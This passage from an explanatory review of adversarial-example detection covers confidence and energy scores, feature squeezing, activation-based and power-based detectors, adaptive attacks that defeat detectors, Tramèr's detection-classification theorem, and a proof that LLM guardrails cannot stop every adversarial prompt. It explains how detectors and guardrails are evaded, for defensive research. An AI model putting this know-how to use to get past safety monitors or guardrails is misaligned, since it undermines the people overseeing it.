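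The record can also understate the damage, because an evasion is recorded only if someone notices the wrong answer, traces it to a deliberate change and publishes the finding. Zhang and colleagues write that the time needed to detect an attack "depends on luck and spot check frequency, or statistical alerts". Attacks that hide something are especially hard to find, because they leave the operator no detection to investigate.

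Suppose 20 attacks succeed against a company in a year, and each has a 1% chance of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, compared with 100% if no attacks had happened. These probabilities are close, so a lack of public reports is only slight evidence that the company is safe. If each attack had a 20% chance of becoming public, all 20 would stay hidden only about 1% of the time, and a lack of reports would be strong evidence.

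The record of reported attacks is more reliable for some kinds of harm than for others. A stolen payment eventually produces a complaint, and a serious car crash brings investigators, although they may miss a sticker that someone has since removed. Other failures may produce no complaint, and the lack of complaints does not show whether such attacks are rare or common. An operator can narrow the uncertainty only by checking a sample of the inputs its classifier has accepted.

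## Can an attack be recognised from a single input?

Detectors that examine one input at a time can catch most attacks designed only to fool the classifier. They do much worse against attacks also designed to evade the detector. In a November 2026 test of such attacks at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the best of five detectors caught fewer than half at a false-positive rate of 5%.

A detector needs a signal that differs between attacked and ordinary inputs. Researchers have looked for one in the classifier's output, how that output changes when the input is disturbed, the network's internal activity, and the electrical power the chip uses.

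### Confidence, entropy and energy

The signals that require the least extra computation are scores the classifier has already computed. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence in its prediction. A detector flags an input when this confidence is low.

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the labels:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

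The entropy of a classifier's output probabilities is 0 when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, when all $k$ labels are equally likely. High entropy is a possible sign of an attack.

The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed for this purpose, uses the raw scores before the softmax:

$$E = -\ln\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \cdots + e^{z_k}\right)$$

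Training tends to lower the energy of inputs that resemble the training data, so high energy is suspicious. The table shows all three measures, calculated from invented scores for panda, gibbon and bus.

| Input | Scores | Confidence | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary panda photograph | 4, 2, 1 | 84% | 0.52 | −4.2 |
| Photograph that makes the classifier hesitate | 2, 1.5, 1 | 51% | 1.02 | −2.7 |
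| Attacked panda photograph | 4, 9, 1 | 99.3% | 0.04 | −9.0 |

The hesitant answer is the most suspicious by every measure, and the attacked photograph is the least suspicious. The attack raised the score of a wrong label, which increased confidence and reduced entropy and energy. Any alert level that flags the attacked photograph would also flag the ordinary one.

Energy carries some information that confidence and entropy lack. If every score in the last row were 4 lower, confidence and entropy would stay the same, but energy would rise from −9.0 to −5.0. Liu and colleagues give a real example with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Its confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which fits none of its labels, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

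On six sets of unfamiliar images, at a false-positive rate of 5%, confidence detected an average of 49% of the images and energy detected 67%. Their average AUROCs were close, at 0.909 for confidence and 0.919 for energy. *TriScore* (2026) still uses energy, but first subtracts each label's average score, because some labels score high whatever the input. However, these methods are designed to detect unfamiliar images that nobody has altered to look familiar.

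The same caution applies to the early evidence that a classifier's confidence can reveal its mistakes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary test images, with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10. The wrong answers still averaged 80% confidence, but the right ones usually had more. A measure closely related to entropy gave much the same results. No attacker caused these mistakes, and an attacker can push the confidence of a wrong answer higher.

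A classifier's confidence on adversarial images depends on the attack. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier whose average confidence on ordinary photographs was 92%. Its average confidence was 95% on images altered by repeated gradient steps and about 98% for most versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. It was 73% for DeepFool, a minimum-distance attack, and 40% to 43% for an attack that altered fewer than a tenth of the pixels.

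A confidence check can catch attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, but it misses those that continue past that point. Xu and colleagues adjusted their attacks to produce high confidence where they could, because a simple check would otherwise have rejected the resulting inputs.

### Does the answer survive a small disturbance?

Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues proposed, simplifies the image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes, rather than relying on low confidence. Ways to simplify the image include rounding its colours to fewer levels, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and averaging similar patches from different parts of the image.

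The classifier runs once on the original image and once on each simplified copy. The suspicion score is the largest difference between the original probabilities and those for a copy:

$$s(x) = \max_j \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left|p_i(x) - p_i(x_j)\right|$$

Here $x_j$ is the copy made by the $j$-th method. The score runs from 0, for identical probabilities, to 2, for complete confidence in two different labels.

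Suppose a classifier gives an ordinary panda photograph probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, and gives its simplified copy 80%, 14% and 6%. The score is about 0.09. If the classifier gives the attacked version a 99.3% probability of being a gibbon, and simplifying it restores the original probabilities, the score is about 1.76. High confidence in the wrong answer makes the attack easier to detect here, provided that simplifying the image undoes it.

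Rounding colour values doesn't always remove the change an attack makes. With 16 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the levels are 17 apart, so a red value of 120 rounds to 119. If an attack lowers the value to 112, it still rounds to 119, and the change is erased. If the attack raises it to 128, it rounds to 136, and the change grows from 8 to 17.

Different methods also suit different attacks. Some versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack change only a few pixels, but by a lot. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 16 levels caught fewer than a fifth of these, while median smoothing caught at least 98%. Xu and colleagues therefore combined several methods. The table shows how well the best combinations caught attacks that had fooled the classifier.

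| Test images | Simplified copies | False-positive rate | Attacks caught | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 4.0% | 98.2% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 4.9% | 84.5% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 8.3% | 85.9% | 0.942 |

These results somewhat overstate how well detection works, because the researchers picked each combination for its performance against the same kinds of attack. The detection rate on CIFAR-10 also fell sharply, to 61.9%, when they used a stricter alert level to reduce the false-positive rate to 1.28%.

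The average detection rates combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 98% to 100% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, but only 55% of those that used repeated gradient steps and 21% of those that used the fast gradient sign method. Xu and colleagues suspected that the last two were missed more often because they make larger changes to the images. That fits the fast gradient sign method, but the repeated-step attack made smaller changes, by both common measures, than a version of Carlini-Wagner that the detector nearly always caught.

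The attacker's goal fits the results better. On both sets of colour photographs, the three attacks designed to produce any wrong label escaped detection more often than every attack designed to produce a particular one. When any wrong label will do, the attack may produce one that the classifier still gives after the image is simplified.

Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the whole detector, but only on handwritten digits. With no limit on the size of the change, the attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as success, and on 24% or 44% when the label had to be a particular wrong one. Many of the altered digits were unrecognisable or obviously suspicious.

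At a budget of 0.3, the success rates fell to 1% and 0%. However, the researchers obtained these figures by trimming attacks found without a limit, so a search within the limit might succeed more often. Varying the rounding at random cut the success rate of unlimited attacks from 68% to 17%, but the rate rose again to about 47% when the attacker accounted for the randomness.

Another kind of detector attacks each input again and measures how hard it is to change the label. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes several. Some count the steps the second attack needs, and others measure the size of the change it makes. These detectors are based on the assumption that an adversarial example lies just across a boundary between labels, so a small change will move it back.

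The linear cat-and-dog classifier used earlier shows when this works. The untouched cat photograph scored +2, and changing its label took a shift of 3.3 steps out of 255 in every value. If an attack stops at a score of −0.1, a shift of less than 0.2 of a step restores the original label, so the attack is easy to detect. An attack that uses its full budget of 8 steps reaches −2.8, and reversing it takes 4.7 steps, so the attacked photograph looks safer than the original by this measure.

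Morimoto and colleagues use the second attack to recover the original label, because rejecting an input is not always enough. For example, a car that rejects an altered stop sign still fails to stop. Their method works least well against attacks that end far from the boundary and those that aim for a label to which the classifier originally gave a low probability.

### Activity inside the network

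Before a network produces its scores, each of its layers turns the image into a long list of numbers, called activations. An attack may produce a normal-looking output through an unusual pattern of activations. To look for such a pattern, a detector needs a description of which activations are normal for the predicted label.

One description uses the average and the spread of each activation. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the average, relative to the usual spread:

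$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(a(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (a(x) - \mu_c)}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations, $\mu_c$ is the average list for label $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The score is based on the assumption that the activations for each label follow a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains.

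Suppose there are only two activations, which vary independently. For images labelled "gibbon", the first averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. An image with activations of 8 and 1 is 3 units from the average in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.5, because the first activation often varies that much. An image with activations of 5 and 3 is closer in a straight line, at 2 units, but its Mahalanobis distance is 4, so it is far more suspicious.

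Local intrinsic dimensionality asks how an input's nearest neighbours are arranged. Along a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a flat surface it multiplies the number by four, and in a solid by eight. The rate of growth therefore gives an estimate of the number of dimensions in which the data spread out around that point. With distances $r_1$ to $r_m$ to the nearest $m$ ordinary examples, in increasing order, the usual estimate is

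$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_m}\right)^{-1}$$

Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four neighbours give an estimate of 1.7, while distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. In the second case the neighbours are all about equally far away, as expected for a point outside the region of ordinary examples. A detector treats a high value as suspicious. Real detectors use many more neighbours, because an estimate from four is very unreliable.

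Researchers began using both measures to detect adversarial examples in 2018. The argument for them is strongest when an attack moves an image away from realistic images, but not every attack does this.

A third approach is to check which parts of an image the network responds to. *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps* (Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann, 2022) traces the activity in a network's last convolutional layer back to the pixels that caused it. The resulting map tended to concentrate on a small region for ordinary photographs and to spread more widely for attacked ones. The detector divides the map into patches of 3 by 3 pixels, computes the entropy of each patch and flags the image if the average is too high.

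When VGG19 classified ImageNet photographs, the detector caught 91.7% to 95.4% of attacked images at a false-positive rate of 1%, depending on which of five attacks produced them, and 95.1% to 97.4% at a rate of 5%. The detector is simple and leaves the classifier unchanged, but the attacks targeted only the classifier. VGG19's average confidence in its wrong answers was only 37% to 59%, so a confidence check might have caught some of the attacked images too.

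### Moving a detector to a new network

When an operator replaces a classifier, a detector built to read the old network's activations no longer works, because the new network represents the same image by different numbers. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) introduces a way to reuse most of the detector.

GraphRectify condenses the activations from each of four stages of the classifier into 128 numbers. It then measures how similar the four sets of numbers are. A small network combines the sets, giving more weight to similar pairs, and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. The researchers trained this detector on ordinary images and on versions attacked with projected gradient descent.

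To move the detector, they freeze the part that combines the four stages. They train a new part that condenses the replacement network's activations, and another that adjusts the result:

$$\tilde{v} = v_{\text{new}} + 0.1\,\tanh\big(R(v_{\text{new}}, v_{\text{old}})\big)$$

Here $v_{\text{new}}$ and $v_{\text{old}}$ are the condensed activations of the new and old networks for the same image, and $R$ is a small trained network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the adjustment can change each number by at most 0.1, so the old network's activations guide the translation but can't replace those of the new network.

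The tests covered CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of street numbers) and STL-10 (photographs in ten classes). They included three changes of network, one to a different family of designs. All four attacks had a budget of 8/255 and tried to fool both the classifier and the detector. The attacks reduced the classifiers' average accuracy from 85% to 9%.

GraphRectify's AUROC averaged 0.877 over all these tests, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. The old detector, reused without adaptation, averaged 0.299, which is worse than guessing because it usually gave attacked images lower suspicion scores than ordinary ones.

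| Share of training images used for the new network | From scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.867 | 0.826 |
| CIFAR-10, 100% | 0.888 | 0.932 |
| SVHN, 1% | 0.771 | 0.903 |
| SVHN, 100% | 0.821 | 0.954 |
| STL-10, 1% | 0.727 | 0.564 |
| STL-10, 100% | 0.840 | 0.870 |

The advantage is largest on SVHN. On STL-10, which has far fewer labelled photographs, training from scratch works better until at least a quarter of the images are available.

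The results for the individual attacks suggest that these AUROCs may be too high. GraphRectify scored 0.836 against the one-step fast gradient sign method, but 0.912 against an attack with 100 steps. An attack with more steps should be at least as good at getting past a detector, so the 100-step attack probably did not find the inputs that are hardest to detect.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. With a fixed alert threshold of 0.5, GraphRectify's detection accuracy was 70.8%, which is much less impressive than an AUROC of 0.877.

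### A second network that checks the first

The same researchers report detection rates for another method. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. If the classifier chooses label $\hat{y}$, the suspicion score is

$$A(x) = 1 - p^{\text{verifier}}_{\hat{y}}(x)$$

For example, if the classifier predicts "gibbon" and the verifier gives "gibbon" a probability of 20%, the score is 0.8. The researchers set a separate alert level for each label so that about 5% of ordinary images with that predicted label trigger an alert.

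The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. The researchers then train it to give the original labels to both ordinary images and attacked ones that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. For each label, they also identify a "signature" of up to 256 activations that best separate genuine images from attacked ones. They use the signature to make the training attacks produce activations more like those of genuine images, but the finished detector doesn't need it.

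Each test of the method used 1,000 successful attacks that were also designed to get past the detector. Projected gradient descent was the only type of attack used in training. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1% false positives | CIFAR-10, 5% | SVHN, 5% | STL-10, 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Projected gradient descent | 21.5 | 38.8 | 41.7 | 46.9 |
| Version with automatic step size | 21.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 | 47.0 |
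| AutoAttack, then refined | 21.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 46.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner style, Euclidean | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 62.0 |

The first three attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the verifier performed as well on the two unfamiliar ones as on the familiar one. The fourth had a Euclidean budget of 3.0. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the detector caught fewer of the fourth attack's inputs than randomly flagging 5% of all inputs would have. Its AUROC against them was still 0.645 on CIFAR-10 and 0.715 on SVHN.

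A Euclidean change of 3.0 is much larger than the verifier's training attacks could make on CIFAR-10, where the limit was 1.7. STL-10 photographs are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size the training budget would allow a change of 5.2. If the experiment used them at full size, as the longer processing time suggests, the larger training changes may explain why the detector did better on STL-10.

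Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four simpler detectors directly, using projected gradient steps designed against each detector's suspicion score. The Mahalanobis version treats each activation separately. The results below are for CIFAR-10.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Verifier | 0.791 | 38.8% |
| Confidence | 0.027 | 0.5% |
| Energy | 0.019 | 0.6% |
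| Mahalanobis distance | 0.006 | 0.0% |
| Simple classifier trained on activations | 0.030 | 0.0% |

AUROCs close to zero mean that these detectors nearly always gave the attacked images lower suspicion scores than ordinary ones, so the attacks made images look unusually normal as well as evading detection.

The verifier's advantage comes from training on attacks. In a separate comparison, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010 without that training. Removing the signatures slightly improved detection, raising the average AUROC from 0.791 to 0.832, but lowered the verifier's accuracy on ordinary images.

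The verifier is thus close to an ordinary adversarially trained classifier and has the same weaknesses. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 85.7%, compared with 93.4% for the classifier it checks, and it protected poorly against a kind of change it hadn't been trained on. One practical benefit is that the original classifier still supplies the answers and keeps its higher accuracy on the images the verifier accepts.

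### Reading the chip's power use

All the detectors so far need the classifier's output or its activations, but a company that buys a device with a sealed classifier may have only the final label. Paul and Zuzak (2026) addressed this case in *AdvScan* by measuring the power used by a microcontroller, a small, cheap chip that can run a simple network.

The operator adds a resistor to the chip's supply line and records the voltage across it while the network computes its last layer. A filter keeps a narrow frequency band that reflects the chip's calculations. In the experiments, the researchers recorded about 100 ordinary inputs for each label, chose one recording at random as a template and calculated how closely the others matched it.

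For a new input, AdvScan compares the recording with the template for the predicted label. With one recording, the test amounts to

$$t = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the new recording and the template, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the correlations for ordinary inputs. A standard formula converts $t$ into the probability of so large a difference arising by chance. The device raises an alert if that probability is below 1 in 100,000. If ordinary correlations average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a value of 0.93 triggers no alert, but 0.90 does.

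Paul and Zuzak argue that attacks leave a trace because they produce unusual activations, which change the chip's calculations. They altered images of the digit 0 so that the network read them as 6. The activations differed clearly from those of ordinary 0s, but so would the activations for any image read as a 6. The power recordings are better evidence, because those for the altered images didn't match those for an ordinary 6.

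The main test used two chips and three small networks, which classified handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and spoken commands. In 318,400 trials, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alerts. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and several versions of Carlini-Wagner.

The paper doesn't report how many of the trials were attacks, so readers can't calculate the exact detection rate, but this matters little. AdvScan caught 99.97% of attacks if they made up half the trials, and 99.87% if they made up only a tenth. These are by far the best results of any detector in this section, but they come from chips that the researchers had calibrated themselves under laboratory conditions.

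They also tested an attacker who knew the method and its alert level. In 500 runs for each of three attacks, no input both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. But the attacker could only weaken an existing attack until the alert stopped, starting from one representative digit and one photograph. The attacker did not search directly for an input with a normal power recording, so this test is much weaker than the one in *Learning to Verify*.

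AdvScan has to be recalibrated whenever the chip or the network changes, because the recordings depend on both. Ageing hardware can cause false alerts, and AdvScan can't distinguish a fault from an attack. In the experiments, a timing signal marked the start and end of the last layer. The buyer of a sealed device would have to find that layer in the recording by its pattern. Paul and Zuzak cite a method for doing this but didn't use it in these experiments.

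### Cost, access and unfamiliar attacks

The detectors differ greatly in what an operator must have to use them.

| Detector | Access needed in use | Extra work per input | Trained on attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, entropy | Probabilities | Almost none | No |
| Energy | Raw scores | Almost none | No |
| Feature squeezing | Probabilities | One extra run per simplified copy | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | Distance calculation | Not necessarily |
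| Response maps | Activations and gradients | One backward pass | No |
| GraphRectify | Activations of old and new networks | One run of the old network | Yes |
| Learning to Verify | Predicted label | One run of the verifier | Yes |
| AdvScan | Predicted label and power supply | About 1.6 ms on the chip | No |

Extra work matters most on small devices. AdvScan adds only 1.6 milliseconds, but this more than doubles the total time, from about 1 millisecond for the network alone to 2.6. Sending the recording to a second chip brings the total delay to 13 milliseconds over a fast connection and 871 over a slow one. The operator can hold back each answer until the check is complete, or release it at once and accept that a warning may come too late.

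For a large image classifier, feature squeezing with three copies roughly quadruples the computation. The verifier roughly doubles it if both networks are the same size, and so does GraphRectify if the old and new networks are the same size.

Detectors trained only on ordinary inputs cannot overfit to a particular attack, which is an advantage against unfamiliar ones. They still rely on assumptions about attacks. Confidence checks work only if the attack leaves the classifier with low confidence, and feature squeezing works only if slightly simplifying the input removes the attack's effect. Neither is true of every attack.

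Training on attacks helps against related attacks, but the verifier's results show that this benefit can disappear when an attack limits its changes by a different measure. An operator who can't predict what kind of change an attacker will make therefore needs test results for several kinds of change, each with its own false-positive rate.

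## Do detectors still work when the attacker knows about them?

Detectors usually fail when the attacker knows about them. Since 2017, researchers have defeated many published detectors by attacking them directly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small input changes as largely unsolved.

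### Why a test must target the detector

An attack aimed only at the classifier isn't designed to evade a detector. If a detector is tested on such attacks, a high detection rate shows how it performs against attackers who don't know it exists. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider such a test "of very limited utility".

One reason to assume the attacker knows about the detector is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a secret, but like an encryption key, it should be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out by querying the system.

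The other reason is that a claim of robustness means no attack within the budget works, and trying a few ready-made attacks is weak evidence for that. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately.

Detectors can catch far fewer attacks when the attacker knows about them. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four simple detectors directly on three sets of images, no detector caught more than 2.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of about 5%.

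### Tramèr's theorem

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detection is only slightly easier than classification, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong, without finding the right label.

The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either returns a label or rejects the input. This system is robust at distance ε on an image if it meets two conditions:

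- It labels the unaltered image correctly. Rejecting it counts as a failure, since otherwise a system that rejected everything would be perfect.
- For every altered version within ε, it either returns the correct label or rejects the input.

Tramèr showed how to turn a system that is robust at ε on some share of images into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at ε/2 on at least the same share. The classifier runs the original system and returns its label if there is one. If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of that input for something the system accepts, and returns the label the system gives it. If the search finds nothing, the classifier guesses.

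Suppose an "image" is a single whole number, and an attacker can change it by at most 8. The system labels values up to 101 "cat", rejects 102 to 108, and labels values of 109 or more "dog". The attacker can move a cat photograph with the value 100 anywhere from 92 to 108. The system will either label the result "cat" or reject it, so it is robust on this image at a budget of 8.

An attacker with half that budget moves the photograph to 104, which the system rejects. The new classifier searches from 100 to 108. The system accepts only 100 and 101 in that range and labels both "cat", so the classifier answers "cat".

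This works for any image on which the system is robust at ε. The attacker moved the image by at most ε/2, and the search covers all images within ε/2 of the altered one. The search therefore always reaches the original, which the system accepts with the right label, and never goes further than ε from it. Within that distance, the system accepts no image with a wrong label, so any accepted image the search finds has the right label.

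The example also shows why the budget has to be halved. If the attacker moves the photograph by 5, to 105, a search of the same width on either side covers 101 to 109. The label is "cat" at one end of that range and "dog" at the other, and the search gives no way to tell which is right.

Engineers use the same idea to correct errors in messages. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in each group of three, but can correct only one.

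Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a neighbour within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. The detector also rejects unaltered images that lie close to a boundary, so its accuracy on clean images drops to the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Checking whether a claimed detection rate is plausible

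Researchers have tested robust classifiers more thoroughly than detectors, so the theorem gives a quick way to check a new detector. If the detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known one, either the detector is an unrecognized breakthrough or the attacks used to test it were too weak.

The check needs the system's robust accuracy with detection, meaning the share of images on which it meets both conditions above. When a paper doesn't report this, Tramèr estimates a lower limit from three other figures:

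$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \ge 1 - (\text{clean error} + \text{false-positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed})$$

One detector for CIFAR-10 photographs had a clean error of 5% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and missed 19% of attacks at a Euclidean budget of 4. These errors add up to 44%, so its robust accuracy was at least 56%. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%.

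Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier much better than the best at the time. The table shows five of the 14. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

| Detector based on | Test images | Budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
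| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Handwritten digits | $L_2$ 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Activations in several layers | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | $L_2$ 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Response to random noise | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to make the Mahalanobis claim plausible. It implies 81% at 10/255, and the RobustBench leader in April 2026 reached only 73.71% at the easier budget of 8/255.

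The last row passes the check, but passing doesn't prove a claim true. It only means that the claim wouldn't be a breakthrough.

The verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested in November 2026 passes easily, and its results are believable largely because they are modest. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's clean error was 6.6%, the false-positive rate was 5.6%, and 57.2% of attacks at 8/255 got through. The formula gives a robust accuracy with detection of at least 31%, which could rise to about 40% if the three kinds of failure overlap. The RobustBench leader has much higher robust accuracy at the same budget without rejecting any inputs, though it was trained on far more data.

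Certified defences also provide some evidence that the theorem's factor of two holds in practice. Their robustness is mathematically proven, so a weak attack can't inflate their scores. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof may be far too slow to use. In the one-number example, it searches nine values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with up to nine options each, so the search could cover up to about $10^{2931}$ combinations. A smarter search might be faster, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it finds an accepted input. A practical detector could therefore exist even if no practical classifier is equally robust at half the distance.

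Tramèr doubts that this loophole helps much, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples can already label every attacked training photograph in CIFAR-10 correctly, but they do much worse on attacked photographs they weren't trained on. The large gains from generated training images, described earlier, fit this view. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, so a detector that implies a much better classifier would still be surprising.

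In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied attackers and defenders with limited resources. They proved that, for classification, a defender can detect adversarial inputs if and only if a defender can answer them correctly. For tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as writing text, they constructed an exception in which a defender can give correct answers but cannot detect the attack.

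A revised version of this work, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), shows that every learnable classification task has either a defence or a single attack that works on all defenders. In both cases, the winning side needs roughly the square of the other side's computing resources. The defence may include a rule for flagging inputs, so the result still holds when a detector is added.

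Tramèr's proof also requires a measure of change in which the distance between two images is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. People usually measure a patch by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, which doesn't meet this requirement. Two images with small patches in opposite corners are each one small patch away from the original, but no small patch turns one into the other. Whether a similar theorem holds for patches is an open question.

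Finally, the theorem doesn't count rejecting an altered image as an error, however slight the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that rejection can cause problems, for example when a car can't read a speed-limit sign and a person has to take over. They tested a system for handwritten digits that had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection at a budget of 0.4 and rejected only 1.8% of clean digits. But for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected some version altered by 0.02 or less, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the system could do so with very small changes.

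Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting a curve. At each point, rejecting an input counts as an error if the change to it is within a given fraction of the budget, and as acceptable if the change is larger. The curve gives Tramèr's measure at a fraction of 0 and ordinary robust accuracy at 1.

### Vassilev's proof about prompts

Language models raise a similar problem, because companies use guardrails to block prompts that ask for forbidden material. In May 2026, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in a journal that no finite set of guardrails is robust to every adversarial prompt. The proof first appeared in the preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025).

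The main version assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. It treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can keep lengthening one by adding harmless sentences.

The proof adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For a large number $n$, the proof considers the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

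A program could go through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until the checker confirms the statement for some prompt, then output that prompt. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number $n$, which takes very few bits to write down (a billion takes 30). For large $n$, the program is therefore much shorter than $n$ bits. If it ever finished, it would output a prompt that supposedly no such short program can output. So it never finishes, which means the checker can't confirm any of these true statements.

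A second version of the proof covers real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but far too large to test them all.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but this last step is weaker than the rest of the argument. The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without confirming that statement. For example, a guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every adversarial one. Such a guardrail would be useless, so the proof needs to show that no useful set of guardrails is robust, but it doesn't include usefulness.

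*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) supports the conclusion more directly. It constructs language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish adversarial prompts from harmless ones, although these models are designed specifically to have this property. Language is also ambiguous. Vassilev gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a request for history, an academic discussion or instructions for a crime.

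None of this applies directly to pixel changes. An adversarial image has to stay close to an original whose label is known, so researchers can define robustness exactly and sometimes achieve it, as the classifier in the one-number example does. As Rando and colleagues point out, a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was, so an attacker writing prompts doesn't have to stay close to any original.

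NIST uses the proof to argue that no fixed set of guardrails is ever complete, so security needs continuous monitoring and updating instead of a "one and done" approach. Its news release describes three parts to this: teams that search for new adversarial prompts before attackers find them, regular updates to block those prompts, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This is possible because the proof shows that such prompts exist but not how to find them.

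The advice doesn't depend on the proof. The long record of broken defences supports it equally well, and that record includes image classifiers.

### Does a detector need to stop every attack?

Defenders reply that these results assume an unrealistically powerful attacker. People outside an organisation usually can't see its intrusion detector's gradients or decisions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* adds that defences against gradient attacks are often resource-intensive and bring little benefit in intrusion detection. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that ordinary security measures outside the model can often prevent an attack or make it less likely to succeed.

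A defender can also limit what attackers learn. The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) reports that restricting the number of queries and lowering the alert threshold made it harder for an automated search to get malicious PDF files past a detector.

A detector that misses many attacks can still expose an attacker who has to make several attempts, provided the attacker can't test them against it privately. If the detector misses 57% of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that five attacks all go undetected is $0.57^5$, or about 6%. But an attacker with a copy of the detector can discard the attempts that would trigger an alert and submit only the rest.

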